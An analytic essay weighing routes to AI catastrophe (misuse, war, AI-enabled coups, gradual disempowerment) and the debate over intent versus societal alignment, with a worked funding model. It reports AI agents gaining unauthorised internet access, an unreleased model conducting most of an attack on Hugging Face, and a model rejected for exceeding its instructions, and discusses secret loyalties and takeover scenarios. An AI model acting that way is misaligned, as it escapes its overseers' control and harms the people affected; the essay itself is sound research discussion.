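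But the trial doesn't contradict Anthropic's CB-1 decision, because it used models from mid-2025. A trial can also miss a real effect if success is rare. Suppose 5 out of 75 novices succeed without AI and 8 out of 75 with it. The success rate would be 60% higher with AI, but a difference of three people could easily be due to chance. And a trial of novices doesn't show how much AI would help a trained biologist, who already has the practical skills and may lack only a plan.

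Barak points out that biological attackers also have to get materials and equipment and avoid detection. Governments can make each of these steps harder, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. In cybersecurity, Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because it makes finding and fixing flaws easy. Some evidence supports this. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Help Net Security that each round of work with Anthropic's models had left fewer flaws to find.

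Humanity could recover from an attack with a known disease, even one that killed millions. The CB-2 threshold is more relevant to existential risk because a new weapon might spread faster or defeat existing medicines, though someone would still have to want to use it on everyone.

### War

Simulations provide some evidence about how AI might behave in a crisis between states. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had language models play the leaders of rival countries. All five models showed some tendency to escalate, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models are now old. No government has to let a language model make the final decision, so the results are more relevant to a general who has ten minutes to decide and asks AI for advice.

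AI could also lead to war without advising anyone. Barak suggests that a nuclear power might fear that AI will soon make its missiles useless, for instance by improving its rival's defences, and so use them first. This argument resembles the older one about AI and nuclear stability. It depends on what leaders believe, so a state might attack because it wrongly expected a breakthrough. But leaders have feared losing their advantage before without starting a nuclear war, and there is no direct evidence of how much AI has changed the odds. It is also uncertain whether a nuclear war would permanently destroy humanity's potential.

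### AI-enabled human takeover

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the argument for this route in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a country needed the cooperation of many people, and soldiers or officials could refuse. Advanced AI might remove this obstacle in stages. First, AI becomes able to do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, and then leaders replace people with systems that obey them. Eventually a small group can take and hold power without help from anyone who might object.

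Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which a group could gain this advantage:

- A head of state or company executive openly makes AI systems loyal to them personally.
- Someone builds secret loyalties into systems that others then deploy in government or the army.
- A few people have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

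The third condition already exists in a mild form. An unreleased model was responsible for most of the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a version with weaker safeguards that only approved organisations can use directly. Neither company used this access to seize power, and the advantage over public models may last only a few months. The advantage would matter more if AI progress became fast enough for a few months' lead to be decisive.

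One objection is that other institutions would have AI too. A parliament could use it to detect illegal orders, and rival companies could help defend the constitution. Barak partly agrees and wants oversight bodies, journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong AI systems. But Barak notes that legislatures and courts have been slower than the executive to adapt to AI, so the executive, which most needs oversight, may get the tools first. Even a successful coup would be existential only if its effects lasted and reached far beyond one country.

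### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, starts from the fact that economies, cultures and states have always needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. This need gives people influence even when nobody intends it to. If AI did the work more cheaply, companies and governments would have reason to replace people, and each replacement would remove some of that influence.

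The losses in different areas could then reinforce one another, even if no single AI system seeks power. Suppose a government gets most of its revenue from companies run by AI and no longer needs its citizens' taxes. Those companies also fund political campaigns and produce most of the news. Citizens can still vote, but they choose among policies that suit the companies, and the resulting laws speed up the replacement of workers.

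Barak doubts that extreme inequality could last in a working democracy. Fear of AI is common among voters in both main US parties, so governments would have to respond if AI caused widespread economic pain. This is a good objection to the scenario where people lose their jobs but keep effective votes. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that votes would lose their influence too. People might also use their own AI advisers to notice this happening and organise against it, if the advisers really served them.

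Job losses alone wouldn't confirm the theory, because a country can replace workers and still let citizens decide what to do with the proceeds. Better evidence would be a government that repeatedly failed to carry out a popular policy on AI because it had come to depend on the systems it was trying to control.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

The routes also differ in how suddenly the damage comes, which is the basis of Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. In the accumulative case, disinformation might destroy trust in elections, automation might impoverish a region, and cyberattacks might make banks unreliable. A drought or financial crisis that the same society would once have survived could then destroy it.

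This differs from gradual disempowerment, which needs no collapse. An AI-run economy could work perfectly while people lost all influence over it. The threshold beyond which society can't recover is the hardest part of Kasirzadeh's hypothesis to test, and Kasirzadeh leaves locating it to other research. Societies have recovered from many severe crises, so evidence that AI causes several kinds of harm at once isn't enough to show that the result would be permanent.

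Barak lists ways things might go wrong by about 2030, including misuse, misalignment, concentration of power and a shift towards authoritarian countries. The list ends with what Barak calls a "hot mess", in which many problems combine and no single one is to blame. Barak guesses that if AI turns out very badly, this is how it would happen. The list covers disasters for the United States as well as for humanity, and Barak expects a good outcome overall, so it is not an estimate of existential risk.

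One of Barak's examples combines several routes. Job losses turn the public against AI, and terrorists then use it in a serious but limited attack. The US government restricts the best models to companies' own research and national security work. China responds with a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and strikes first. The immediate cause is war, but misuse, secrecy and economic disruption all contribute.

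This exact chain is unlikely, but Barak's guess is more plausible if many different chains could end equally badly.

Some researchers think the debate rests too heavily on speculation. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims with little support. Few of the papers considered politics, infrastructure or the power of large technology companies. Their literature search dates from September 2024, before the incidents at OpenAI. In those incidents developers lost control of particular systems, which answers part of the criticism. But the incidents don't show that such a loss could lead to the end of human control everywhere.

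### Causes that serve several routes

Competition between developers could contribute to all five routes. A company in a hurry may test a model less carefully, which makes misaligned takeover and misuse more likely. It may also sell AI to any government or employer that wants to replace people. Competition between states adds a motive for war.

Events in 2026 show both competitive pressure and its limits. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing some work on its models while Anthropic insisted it had no need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to go public, so OpenAI's pause shows that competition doesn't always prevent caution. But the pause was short, and OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. It paused training again in September, and by November it had resumed and released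 GPT-6.2 Astra, days before Anthropic's expected stock market debut, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI rushed, since it had also cut off the models' internet access during training.

Weak security is a more direct common cause. OpenAI staff saw signs of unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but those who later handled the problem did not understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. A company that overlooks what its own agents are doing might also overlook a spy stealing a model for a foreign army, or an employee giving a model a secret loyalty. Better security would make unauthorised actions by agents,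 theft and secret loyalties harder.

Some skills also serve more than one route, and better hacking ability raises the risk on at least two, misuse and misalignment. A model that can break into a power station is dangerous if a criminal uses it, and also if it breaks in without being told to. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra says the company strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions "whether that's due to misuse or misalignment".

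Weak institutions make it harder for outsiders to stop any of this. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praises OpenAI's decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. The company might choose differently next time, and the public would have no say. Slow courts and outdated laws would also help a president who wanted to misuse AI and leave citizens with few ways to resist gradual disempowerment.

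Because of these shared causes, an estimate that treats the routes as independent probably overstates the total risk, if the separate probabilities are right. Nobody has measured how strongly each cause affects each route, so the size of the error is unknown. The five routes are still partly separate dangers. Perfect computer security would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, but it wouldn't stop an elected president from giving orders to an obedient army.

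### When lowering one risk raises another

The clearest conflict is over obedience. OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it went beyond its instructions. A model that never did so would pose less risk of misaligned takeover, but it would also obey the president in the earlier example who orders the arrest of the opposition. Barak has the same worry about AI tax inspectors told to go after a government's opponents.

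Developers could train AI to refuse such orders. Barak supports giving it a good character but doesn't think this would be enough. A system inside a secret military network may know too little to tell a coup from a lawful operation, and armed forces will want systems that follow predictable rules. Barak also objects to an AI that leaks state secrets whenever it judges this right. An AI free to disobey a bad president could also disobey a good one, which would bring back some of the risk of misaligned takeover.

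A similar conflict arises over who can use the best models, as the interviewees' dispute over open-source AI showed. Restricting the models to approved users makes misuse harder, but gives those users an advantage over everyone else. Barak prefers narrow restrictions aimed at measurable dangers, combined with monitoring that might deter attackers by exposing their plans. But monitoring reduces privacy, and private communication protects people against authoritarian governments. To limit the loss of privacy, Barak suggests that only AI monitors should see users' data, under strict rules about what they may report.

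Even a pause in AI development could reduce some risks and increase others. It would give researchers time to improve alignment. But if companies stopped training new models and kept selling existing ones, Barak warns, they might compete even harder for customers. A pause could also protect the leading companies from new rivals. Checking that every country obeyed it might require very intrusive inspections, and whoever ran them would gain power.

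Some measures seem to avoid these conflicts. Early detection of new viruses and faster vaccines would limit the harm from an AI-assisted biological attack without making anyone's AI more obedient, and would help against natural pandemics too. Technical work to make AI trustworthy would reduce the risk from several routes if courts and parliaments used it to check the government, though the government could use the same work to make its own systems more reliable.

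## What follows for intent alignment, societal alignment and governance

If AI could cause an existential catastrophe by several routes, intent alignment, which means building AI systems that obey their operators, would leave some of those routes open. But researchers shouldn't necessarily switch away from it, because societal alignment and governance may depend on systems that reliably follow instructions. The best division of effort depends on how likely intent alignment is to fail, how much work each field already gets, and whether the same work can block several routes.

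### The argument that obedient AI could increase the risk

The 2022 post *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that solving intent alignment would not reduce existential risk from AGI enough and might increase it. Its author is probably the EA Forum user johnjnay (2022), who linked to it under a related post, *AGI misalignment x-risk may be lower due to an overlooked goal specification*.

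The argument begins with an AI that carries out one person's intentions with superhuman skill. In practice, many people would have such systems and want different things. The systems would act on these conflicting wishes much faster than courts, elections or negotiations could settle them. An AI could not act as judge either, because people would accept its rulings only if they endorsed the process, and on this view only democratic procedures run by humans can win that acceptance. Conflicts would therefore probably get out of control and might lead to an existential catastrophe.

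For example, two neighbouring states might each tell an AI to protect the national power grid. One system breaks into the other country's network to disable a suspected weapon, and the second retaliates within seconds, before ministers can negotiate. Both systems have followed their instructions, and both governments only wanted security.

The speed of the conflict is the step most open to objection. A government that wants to avoid war can order an obedient system to wait for approval. But a government that expects its rival to strike without waiting may not dare to do so. It would need an agreement that both sides could check, and negotiating one is a task for governance.

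The author also argues that people with obedient AI would have a reason to obstruct societal alignment, because they would lose power if their systems had to answer to everyone else. They would also have more power to obstruct it, and their advantage would probably grow. The order therefore matters. If societal alignment came first, powerful systems that served society could help prevent people from building merely obedient ones, or limit the damage if they did.

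The author wants AI to learn its values from democratic deliberation and human methods of settling disputes, with regular updates. One version would use laws, regulations and court opinions. The author considers such institutions well developed in the United States, the country most likely to build AGI. But an AI aligned with American values could also affect a farmer in Kenya, who has no vote in American elections.

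The post's central claim is that intent-aligned AGI would be much more dangerous than societally aligned AGI. Even if this is true, intent-aligned AGI could still be much safer than AGI that obeys nobody. Solving intent alignment increases the total risk only if it raises the risk from human conflict and misuse by more than it lowers the risk of misaligned takeover. The post gives no estimate of either change.

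### Replies to the argument

One commenter thought the author had missed why people concentrate on intent alignment. Some researchers believe that a sufficiently powerful AI trained by current methods could not faithfully pursue any goal, because it would end up seeking power or gaming its reward. Yudkowsky's example of a modest goal is to make two strawberries identical down to their cells without causing anything strange or disruptive. If nobody can get an AI to do that safely, having a parliament choose its goal instead of a company would not make it safer.

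The same commenter mentioned surveys suggesting that many people in AI safety organisations see the risk as disjunctive. The commenter concluded that aligning AI with society's values was important but that this was no reason to dismiss intent alignment. The 2020 survey supports this conclusion, but it doesn't show how much effort each kind of work should get.

The author replied that a collapse into power-seeking is at least as much a threat to intent alignment as to societal alignment, and may be a greater one, because one person's goals would be less comprehensive and less carefully written. The author also said that the post objected to technical research that makes AI more capable and brings obedient AGI closer, not to studying the dangers of intent-aligned systems. The author believed most alignment research at the time had those two effects.

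The first part is a fair defence of the post's comparison, but it also strengthens the commenter's case. If both kinds of alignment need a reliable way to give an AI a goal, research that finds such a way helps with both. For example, the same training method might teach a model to follow its user's instructions or a legal code. The second part depends on how much alignment research speeds up AI, and the author offers no evidence about this.

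Another commenter argued that sufficiently strong intent alignment implies societal alignment, because every request contains an unspoken condition not to disrupt social order. For example, someone who asks a robot for milk doesn't want it to rob a shop. The reply was that many people do want to disrupt social order. The president in the earlier example, who orders the arrest of the opposition, attaches no such condition to the order.

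*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* makes the same point using the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of what an AI could follow: a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their interests, or moral values. Only the last goes beyond the relationship between the AI and the person it serves, so even an AI that perfectly understood its owner's interests might ignore everyone else's.

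Commenters who accepted that obedient AI could be dangerous proposed opposite remedies. One believed that a thoughtful, altruistic team could use it to speed up its own moral reasoning, but that researchers might have to keep a solution secret if companies and criminals could easily use it. Another wanted to distribute AI as widely as possible so that no small group could dominate. The author expected something between control by a single well-meaning team and an even balance of power, in which case neither remedy would work as intended.

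### Harm to people outside the transaction

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) draws a similar distinction in economic terms. An AI system has direct alignment if it accomplishes its operator's goals. Direct alignment is close to intent alignment, but it requires the system to succeed as well as try. Social alignment concerns the system's effects on larger groups or on society, including externalities, which are harms or benefits to people who had no part in the decision.

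The two problems call for different solutions. Engineers can improve direct alignment by making the system carry out its goals more reliably. But if a social alignment problem arises because the operator wants something that harms other people, greater reliability doesn't solve it and may produce the harm more efficiently.

For instance, a company might have to choose between releasing a new model in March and testing it until June. An early release would earn an extra $2 billion but raise the probability of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If the company is worth $500 billion and a catastrophe would wipe it out, its own expected loss is:

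0.001 × $500 billion = $0.5 billion

The company therefore expects to gain $1.5 billion. But if a catastrophe would cost everyone else $100 trillion, their expected loss is $100 billion. This can be true even if the model always does exactly what the company wants.

The usual remedy for an externality is to make whoever causes the harm pay for it, through a tax or a lawsuit. This works for a lorry firm that damages a bridge, but an AI company couldn't pay $100 trillion in damages, and after human extinction there would be nobody to sue. For existential risks, the rules have to work before the harm occurs, for example by requiring independent tests before release.

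Korinek and Balwit conclude that social alignment makes governance more important. Governments and other institutions would have to enforce existing norms on AI developers and operators and design new norms for the systems themselves. A new norm might require a trading agent to stop when a financial regulator tells it to, even if its owner wants it to continue. Engineers would have to make this possible, but without a legal requirement the owner might not pay for it.

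Jonker (2023) argues that current AI safety research leaves out social alignment. A commenter on the 2022 post blamed this partly on the work being less technically interesting and involving groups with competing interests who might get angry with the researcher. The commenter expected the field to grow mainly when laws and regulators created demand for it.

### Critch's case against relying on single-system alignment

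Creating that demand is central to Critch's argument in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020). Most alignment research concerns what Critch calls "single/single" interactions, between one person and one AI system. He thinks progress on these is not enough to prevent an existential catastrophe, because many people and many AI systems will affect one another.

Society might not be safe even if each AI system seems to be, partly because of scale. If AI systems carry out a million operations, any of which might lead to extinction, we need to be about 99.99994% sure that each one won't in order to be just 55% sure that none will (0.9999994¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55). This assumes the operations are independent. If they all fail for the same reason, the requirement is less strict, but a single mistake could affect every system.

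Critch believes computer scientists can help most by preparing for "governance demands", meaning social and political pressure for AI to have or avoid certain effects on society. A legislature is unlikely to require something that looks technically impossible, and companies can more easily dismiss a demand as unreasonable when the necessary method is ten years away than when someone has already published one that works. Critch therefore argues that researchers should guess which demands will arise over the next 10 to 30 years and start solving them now.

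His examples include interpretability, which studies what happens inside AI models, and fairness in machine learning. Both meet existing demands. He is even keener on computational social choice, which studies ways to combine many people's preferences into one decision, because he expects demand for it to come later.

Critch scored ten research areas for how much they help existential safety, and called the scores entirely subjective. Preference learning, in which an AI learns what a person wants, got 1 out of 10. Computational social choice got 7, and accountability, which concerns many people and many systems, got 8. Interpretability also got 8, although he classed it as single/single, meaning that it concerns one person and one AI system. The four single/single areas average 4.75, compared with 7 for the three areas that involve many people. His scores therefore support more work on society-wide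 problems, but not abandoning technical work on individual systems.

Some of the scores are low because companies will do the work anyway. They can't sell unreliable products, so they have good reason to make AI robust to changing conditions. Progress of this kind may also have a downside. *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, which covers an earlier report that Critch co-wrote, warns that solving some single/single problems could speed up the deployment of powerful AI. The 2022 post raised a similar objection to research on intent alignment.

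A commenter on Critch's essay restated the issue by separating "atomic" alignment, between one system and one user, from "social" alignment, between all AI systems and society as a whole. The outcome depends on whether each keeps pace with AI's abilities:

| | Atomic alignment | Social alignment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | Falls behind | Not enough to help | AI serves no user and almost nothing of value survives |
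| Outcome B | Keeps up | Falls behind | A minority gains absolute power and abuses it, or factions go to war |
| Outcome C | Keeps up | Keeps up | A good future for everyone |

The commenter considered C best and B arguably better than A, though B could also be worse if, for example, it included a dictatorship that tortured its subjects for centuries. Priorities then depend on how fast each kind of alignment would progress without extra help, how difficult each is, whether one depends on the other, and how bad B would be for people outside the ruling minority. The commenter was not convinced that these considerations favoured social alignment.

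A second commenter asked why a company or government couldn't use ordinary aligned AI to represent its shareholders or citizens. The first replied that someone would still have to decide how to combine many people's wishes. If there were only a few systems, anyone who hijacked the channel people used to give instructions would gain enormous power. Giving each person their own system might cost too much.

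The second commenter also asked why a group that had already gained power would choose to use social alignment techniques. This is a strong objection to treating the problem as purely technical. A government would have to make the techniques compulsory while it could still enforce the law against that group.

In his reply, Critch said that most of his probability of human extinction from advanced AI came from harmful processes that continue regardless of which people or systems take part. Competition, for example, can continue after a cautious company drops out. *Alignment is not all you need* describes how competition could undermine even a complete technical solution. Companies rushing to deploy AI first might not apply the solution properly, and those that slowed down might lose their lead to less careful rivals.

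### The case for putting intent alignment first

One of the two main arguments for giving priority to intent alignment is that misaligned takeover accounts for most of the risk, as Soares believes. Someone who agrees has little reason to work on misuse now, even if it might become a serious problem once alignment is solved.

The other argument is that later work depends on intent alignment. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* recommends building AGI that follows instructions, because developers could then launch it without first solving ethics. They could question the system, correct it as they built it, and order it to stop, which would reduce but not eliminate the danger of giving it the wrong goals. A system that acted on its own understanding of what is good might resist correction when its developers discovered a mistake in that understanding.

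A simple model shows how far this dependence matters. Let a be the probability that intent alignment succeeds, and g the probability that people avoid all other AI catastrophes if it does. If a failure of intent alignment is always fatal, then:

P(no AI catastrophe) = a × g

Work on alignment raises a, and work on societal alignment and governance raises g. The table shows the effect of adding ten percentage points to each:

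| a | g | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | After adding 10 points to a | After adding 10 points to g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 16% | 24% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| 90% | 60% | 54% | 60% | 63% |

If both kinds of work are equally productive, someone who thinks intent alignment will probably fail should work on it, while someone who is confident it will succeed should work on societal alignment. All three rows assume that societal alignment is useless without intent alignment, so this dependence does not by itself justify putting intent alignment first. Different estimates of success also help explain why people who agree that both are necessary can recommend different research.

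The work also does not have to follow the order in which its results are needed. A treaty may take ten years to negotiate, and a government that waited for a technical solution might find that a small group already controlled that solution. Working in sequence makes most sense for problems that nobody can study properly until capable, obedient systems exist. It makes less sense for laws on who may command an AI-run army, which a legislature could write now.

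### Whether the 2020 survey can set priorities

In March 2023, Maxime Riché tried to derive research priorities from the survey by Clarke and colleagues. He matched each scenario with a field that might prevent it and compared how much of the risk each field covered. By this measure, work on cooperation was half as important as work on the hard version of AI alignment, and partial alignment was as important as alignment. The results changed little when he allowed some scenarios to happen before others.

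Sam Clarke doubted that the survey could support such conclusions. He pointed out that respondents were very uncertain, that the scenarios overlapped, and that fields did not correspond one to one with scenarios. He thought certain kinds of cooperation would make both war and misaligned takeover less likely. He also thought it was much more useful to compare specific plans than broad categories such as "cooperation" and "alignment".

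Riché replied that uncertainty was a reason to spread effort over several fields and to improve the estimates, but not to ignore the survey when nothing more reliable was available. He thought the three takeover scenarios overlapped little with war and misuse. He accepted that a more precise model would help, but defended broad comparisons because they took much less work. He then asked whether the survey at least showed that technical alignment, governance, cooperation and the prevention of misuse were within a factor of ten of one another in importance, but Clarke doesn't seem to have answered.

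Riché is right that the survey has some value despite the uncertainty. His narrower claim also holds for the average respondent, who gave misaligned takeover about three times the conditional share of war or misuse, but there was no consensus on this. Some individuals gave much more uneven shares. Someone who gives takeover 70% and war 5% thinks takeover is 14 times as likely to be the cause.

Clarke is right about the link between scenarios and fields, and that link is the most serious problem for Riché's calculation. A treaty that slowed an arms race might reduce every kind of risk on the list, but the calculation would count only one of those reductions. Clarke's preference for specific plans also makes sense for funders. "Cooperation" could mean a hotline between two nuclear powers or a theoretical paper on bargaining, and the effects of the two might differ by far more than a factor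 of ten.

Riché said his claim was only about importance, a term he took from the framework used by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. The framework also considers tractability (how much of a problem extra effort would solve) and neglectedness (how little effort it already gets). These two factors could reverse the order of priorities even if he is right about importance.

### Dividing an imaginary budget

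For example, suppose a funder puts the total risk at 10% and uses conditional shares that roughly match the averages in the 2020 survey. With 15% for each of the five named scenarios and 25% for "other scenarios", the shares sum to 100%. The three takeover scenarios then contribute 4.5 percentage points of risk, war and misuse 1.5 points each, and other scenarios 2.5 points.

The funder has an extra $50 million to spend. For now, assume that each field affects only one kind of risk, and that current spending is as follows:

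| Field | Risk it addresses | Size of the risk | Current spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | Misaligned takeover | 4.5 points | $120 million |
| Societal alignment | Misuse | 1.5 points | $10 million |
| Governance | War | 1.5 points | $20 million |

The spending figures are invented. Assume also, as in the earlier discussion of Ord's rule, that each doubling of a field's spending removes the same fraction of the original risk. If p is the size of the risk and t is the fraction that each doubling removes, then:

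risk removed = t × p × log₂(new spending / old spending)

The logarithm is the number of doublings. For example, going from $10 million to $40 million is two doublings, so if t is 10%, the increase removes 0.1 × 1.5 × 2 = 0.3 points of the risk from misuse.

The value of the next dollar is proportional to t × p divided by a field's current spending. If t is 10% for every field, the first dollars should go to societal alignment, because 1.5/10 is greater than 1.5/20 for governance or 4.5/120 for intent alignment. Once societal alignment reaches $20 million, the funder should split the remaining money evenly between societal alignment and governance. When both reach $40 million, an extra dollar is worth the same in all three fields, and the $50 million is spent.

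Different assumptions give different answers:

| Assumptions | Intent alignment | Societal alignment | Governance | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey shares, every t = 10% | $0 | $30 million | $20 million | 0.45 points |
| Survey shares, t = 20% for intent alignment | $30 million | $15 million | $5 million | 0.54 points |
| Takeover has a 90% share, every t = 10% | $50 million | $0 | $0 | 0.45 points |

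In the first case, spending the whole budget on intent alignment would reduce risk by only 0.23 points, about half as much as the best plan, even though misaligned takeover is three times as likely as either of the other named risks. Summit attendees who wanted more resources for AI-enabled human takeover may have reasoned this way. In the second case, intent alignment is more tractable and gets most but not all of the money. In the third, the remaining 10% of the conditional probability is split between war (2.5%), misuse (2.5%) and other scenarios (5%). Misaligned takeover is then so much more likely that intent alignment deserves the whole budget, even though more is already spent on it.

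The best allocation also depends on the size of the budget. Under the assumptions of the first case, a donor with $10 million should give it all to societal alignment. So the field can spread its effort even if each small donor or researcher concentrates on one problem. Concentration may also be better if small sums achieve nothing, as when a new laboratory needs $40 million to do any useful work.

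These results still depend on the one-to-one matching that Clarke rejected. The funder might instead spend the $50 million on outside inspectors for AI companies, who would look for agents exceeding their permissions, stolen models and secret military projects. If the inspectors reduced the risk of takeover by 4% and the risks of misuse and war by 10% each, they would remove:

(0.04 × 4.5) + (0.10 × 1.5) + (0.10 × 1.5) = 0.48 points

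This is slightly more than the best plan in the first case. But the inspectors would look like a poor investment to anyone who considered only one risk. For example, they would remove 0.15 points of the risk from misuse, while spending the same money on societal alignment would remove 0.39. If the inspectors also reduced the risk from "other scenarios" by 4%, their total would rise to 0.58 points. Work that helps against several routes is especially attractive to someone who is unsure which route is most likely, because its value changes less when the estimates are wrong.

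The calculation should also count harmful side effects. In the first case, spending $50 million on intent alignment reduces takeover risk by 0.23 points. If the extra obedience also raised the risk of misuse by a tenth, or 0.15 points, the net benefit would fall to 0.08 points. If it raised that risk by a sixth, or 0.25 points, the spending would slightly increase the total risk, as the 2022 post warned. Nobody has measured how large this effect would be.
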